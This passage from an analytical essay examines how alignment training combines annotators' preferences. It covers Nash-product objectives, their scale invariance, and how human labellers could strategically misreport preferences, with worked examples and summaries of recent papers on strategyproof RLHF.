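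If we maximize the sum of the logarithms of people's gains minus the penalty, scale invariance still holds, because multiplying Ann's gains by ten adds the same amount to every policy's score. If we maximize the raw product minus the penalty, multiplying her gains by ten makes the product ten times as large but leaves the penalty unchanged, which has the same effect as dividing the penalty by ten.

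For example, suppose the reference model gives answers A and B half the time each. Ann's honest gains are 5 from A and 3 from B, and Ben's are 1 from A and 3.5 from B. The table shows how often the trained model gives A, Ann's favourite. The penalty's weight is 5 for the raw product, 0.5 for the logarithms and 0.66 for the utilitarian sum, so that all three give the same result when Ann and Ben are honest.

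| Ann's gains | Raw product minus penalty | Sum of logarithms minus penalty | Utilitarian sum minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 10 | 47% | 32% | 3% |
| Honest | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Multiplied by 10 | 8% | 32% | Almost 100% |

Under the raw product, inflation hurts Ann. Without a penalty, the product is largest when the model always gives answer B, and inflating her gains moves the model further toward B. She does better by answering less decisively, which keeps the model close to a reference that often gives her A. Someone who wanted the model to change more would have an incentive to answer more decisively.

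*Beyond Compromise* (2026) puts the penalty inside each objective's return. The product of these returns would not be scale invariant either, because inflating Ann's rewards would shrink the penalty's share of her return but not of Ben's. With a weight of 1 in the same example, multiplying her gains by ten lowers the frequency of A from 35 to 29 per cent.

### Nash products in recent alignment research

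*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) proposes building Nash or egalitarian welfare into reward models. Several projects have since used some form of the Nash product, though often for purposes other than settling disagreements between annotators.

*GTAlign* (2025) trains a language model to maximize the square root of the product of the user's welfare and its own. A formula computes each welfare from the answer's quality and costs, and the model's also includes a score for its reasoning. If either welfare is zero, so is the product, which is meant to keep training from ignoring one side. Higher values were associated with higher user ratings. The designers write both formulas, so neither side reports its own welfare.

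*TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) aims to make personalized models equally accurate for everyone. It cites a model that was right 54 per cent of the time for Trump supporters and 62 per cent for Obama supporters. Its training objective adds each social group's return to a multiple of the logarithm of that return, with a small constant added inside the logarithm. Training with this objective reduced the differences in accuracy between groups. The objective is not scale invariant, because doubling a group's return also doubles the part outside the logarithm. That matters little here, since the rewards measure correctness, consistency and style rather than what the groups claim to want.

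The product can also be used to choose individual training steps. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a method that combines the gradients of several objectives, meaning the directions in which each would change the model. It weights them so that each objective's weight times its gain from the step is about 1, which is the same 1/u weighting as before. Doubling one objective's gradient halves its weight and leaves the step unchanged. But invariance to the scale of the rewards is only approximate, because the method keeps the weights within fixed limits and because each gradient includes the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so doubling a reward does not double the whole gradient.

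*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a family of welfare functions that includes the Nash product at an earlier stage, to decide whose preferences to ask about. An AI predicts most people's choices, and a person's utility is the accuracy of those predictions. The main experiments use the average and a function that gives more weight to the worst-off than the Nash product does. When that function was combined with extra weight on a designated group, human labels for a fifth of the comparisons closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels.

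### Strategic labellers

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who answer as if they had a different reward function. The rewards are weighted sums of a response's features. The goal is to maximize average utility, so the paper does not analyse the Nash product. It proves that annotators can manipulate existing methods that maximize the average or the lowest utility.

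In their worst case, one labeller ruins the outcome for everyone else for a tiny gain. Suppose nine people value response a at 1 and response b at 0, while a tenth values a at 0 and b at 0.01. The tenth person claims to love a feature of b that nobody cares about. If rewards are capped at 9, this false claim can outweigh the other nine people's preferences.

Suppose the liar tries the same lie on the later version of Zhong and colleagues' rule, with a constant of 10. If the liar reports 0 for a and 9 for b, response a still wins, because nine people's small gains multiply to more than one person's large gain. But the liar can also claim to dislike a. The cap applies to the liar's preferences over all features combined, so the rewards could be −6.4 for a and 6.4 for b. Response b's product is then nearly twice as large as a's, so the Nash product makes this attack harder but does not prevent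 it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average utility. They prove this by turning the training problem into an election and applying the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

They then propose a method that is approximately strategyproof under the extra assumption that the policy can adjust the average level of each feature independently of the others. The method fits each labeller's reward function separately and takes the median weight for each feature, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. If the median is positive, the policy provides as much of the feature as possible, and if it is negative, as little as possible. Labellers therefore gain nothing by exaggerating a weight without changing its sign. Because of estimation errors, a labeller may still gain by lying, but quadrupling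 the number of comparisons per labeller halves the upper limit on that gain. The method's average utility also approaches the best possible as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set aside the problem of estimating preferences and ask how to combine them. They also assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, and measure everyone's welfare from a baseline where the model chooses between two responses by tossing a coin. They prove that two kinds of rule are strategyproof:

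- Voting by issues: people vote on each choice the model will face, and more votes for a response never make it less likely.
- Random dictatorship: the model follows a randomly chosen person, with probabilities fixed in advance. A single trained model can reproduce the average result, at least approximately.

In both cases only the direction of a preference counts, not its size. A person's welfare is a sum over separate choices, so voting honestly on each one is best. Hylland's theorem does not rule out voting by issues here, because it assumes that people may have any utilities, while the utilities here are restricted to weighted sums of features.

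Neither result covers the Nash product, which Wojtowicz and colleagues mention only in a closing question. A small example shows that it would not be strategyproof in their setting. Suppose a model answers equally many legal and medical questions. Ann always wants the cautious answer, and Ben always wants the direct one. Ann's stakes are 60 for legal questions and 40 for medical ones, and Ben's are 20 and 80, the same as for the two goods earlier. The baseline is a coin toss on every question.

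| Rule | Cautious answers, legal | Cautious answers, medical | Ann's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product, both honest | 100% | 6% | 12.5 | 25 |
| Nash product, Ann reports 21 and 79 | 100% | 37% | 24.8 | 0.3 |
| Random dictatorship, equal chances | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Ann's lie nearly doubles her gain and leaves Ben with almost nothing. She lies only about which questions matter more to her, not about which answers she prefers. Random dictatorship removes the reward for that lie, but it gives neither of them more than the coin toss would, because it cannot trade legal questions for medical ones.

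Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how badly random dictatorship can do compared with the largest total welfare. The worst cases involve a small group with a very strong preference and a large majority with a weak opposite one. They did not find this pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems or language-model responses, and the loss was limited. The language-model data came from 2,387 annotators. These experiments compare the rules using people's recorded choices and do not test what happens when people choose in order to influence the result.

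Kim and colleagues limit the power of groups instead of trying to make every individual honest. Under their rule, a group that misreports can raise the probability of its favourite response only up to a limit that depends on its share of the population, and only a group that includes everyone can make its favourite certain. The Nash product does not meet this standard. Suppose 80 per cent of people value response y at 1 and z at 0.9, and the other 20 per cent have the opposite values. With honest reports, the product is largest when the model always gives y. If the minority claims that y is worth nothing to them, the product is largest when the model always gives z.

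No published experiment appears to have tested strategic reporting under a Nash objective, so we don't know whether real annotators would discover selective firmness. We also don't know how much they could gain from it when their answers are noisy and they cannot see anyone else's.
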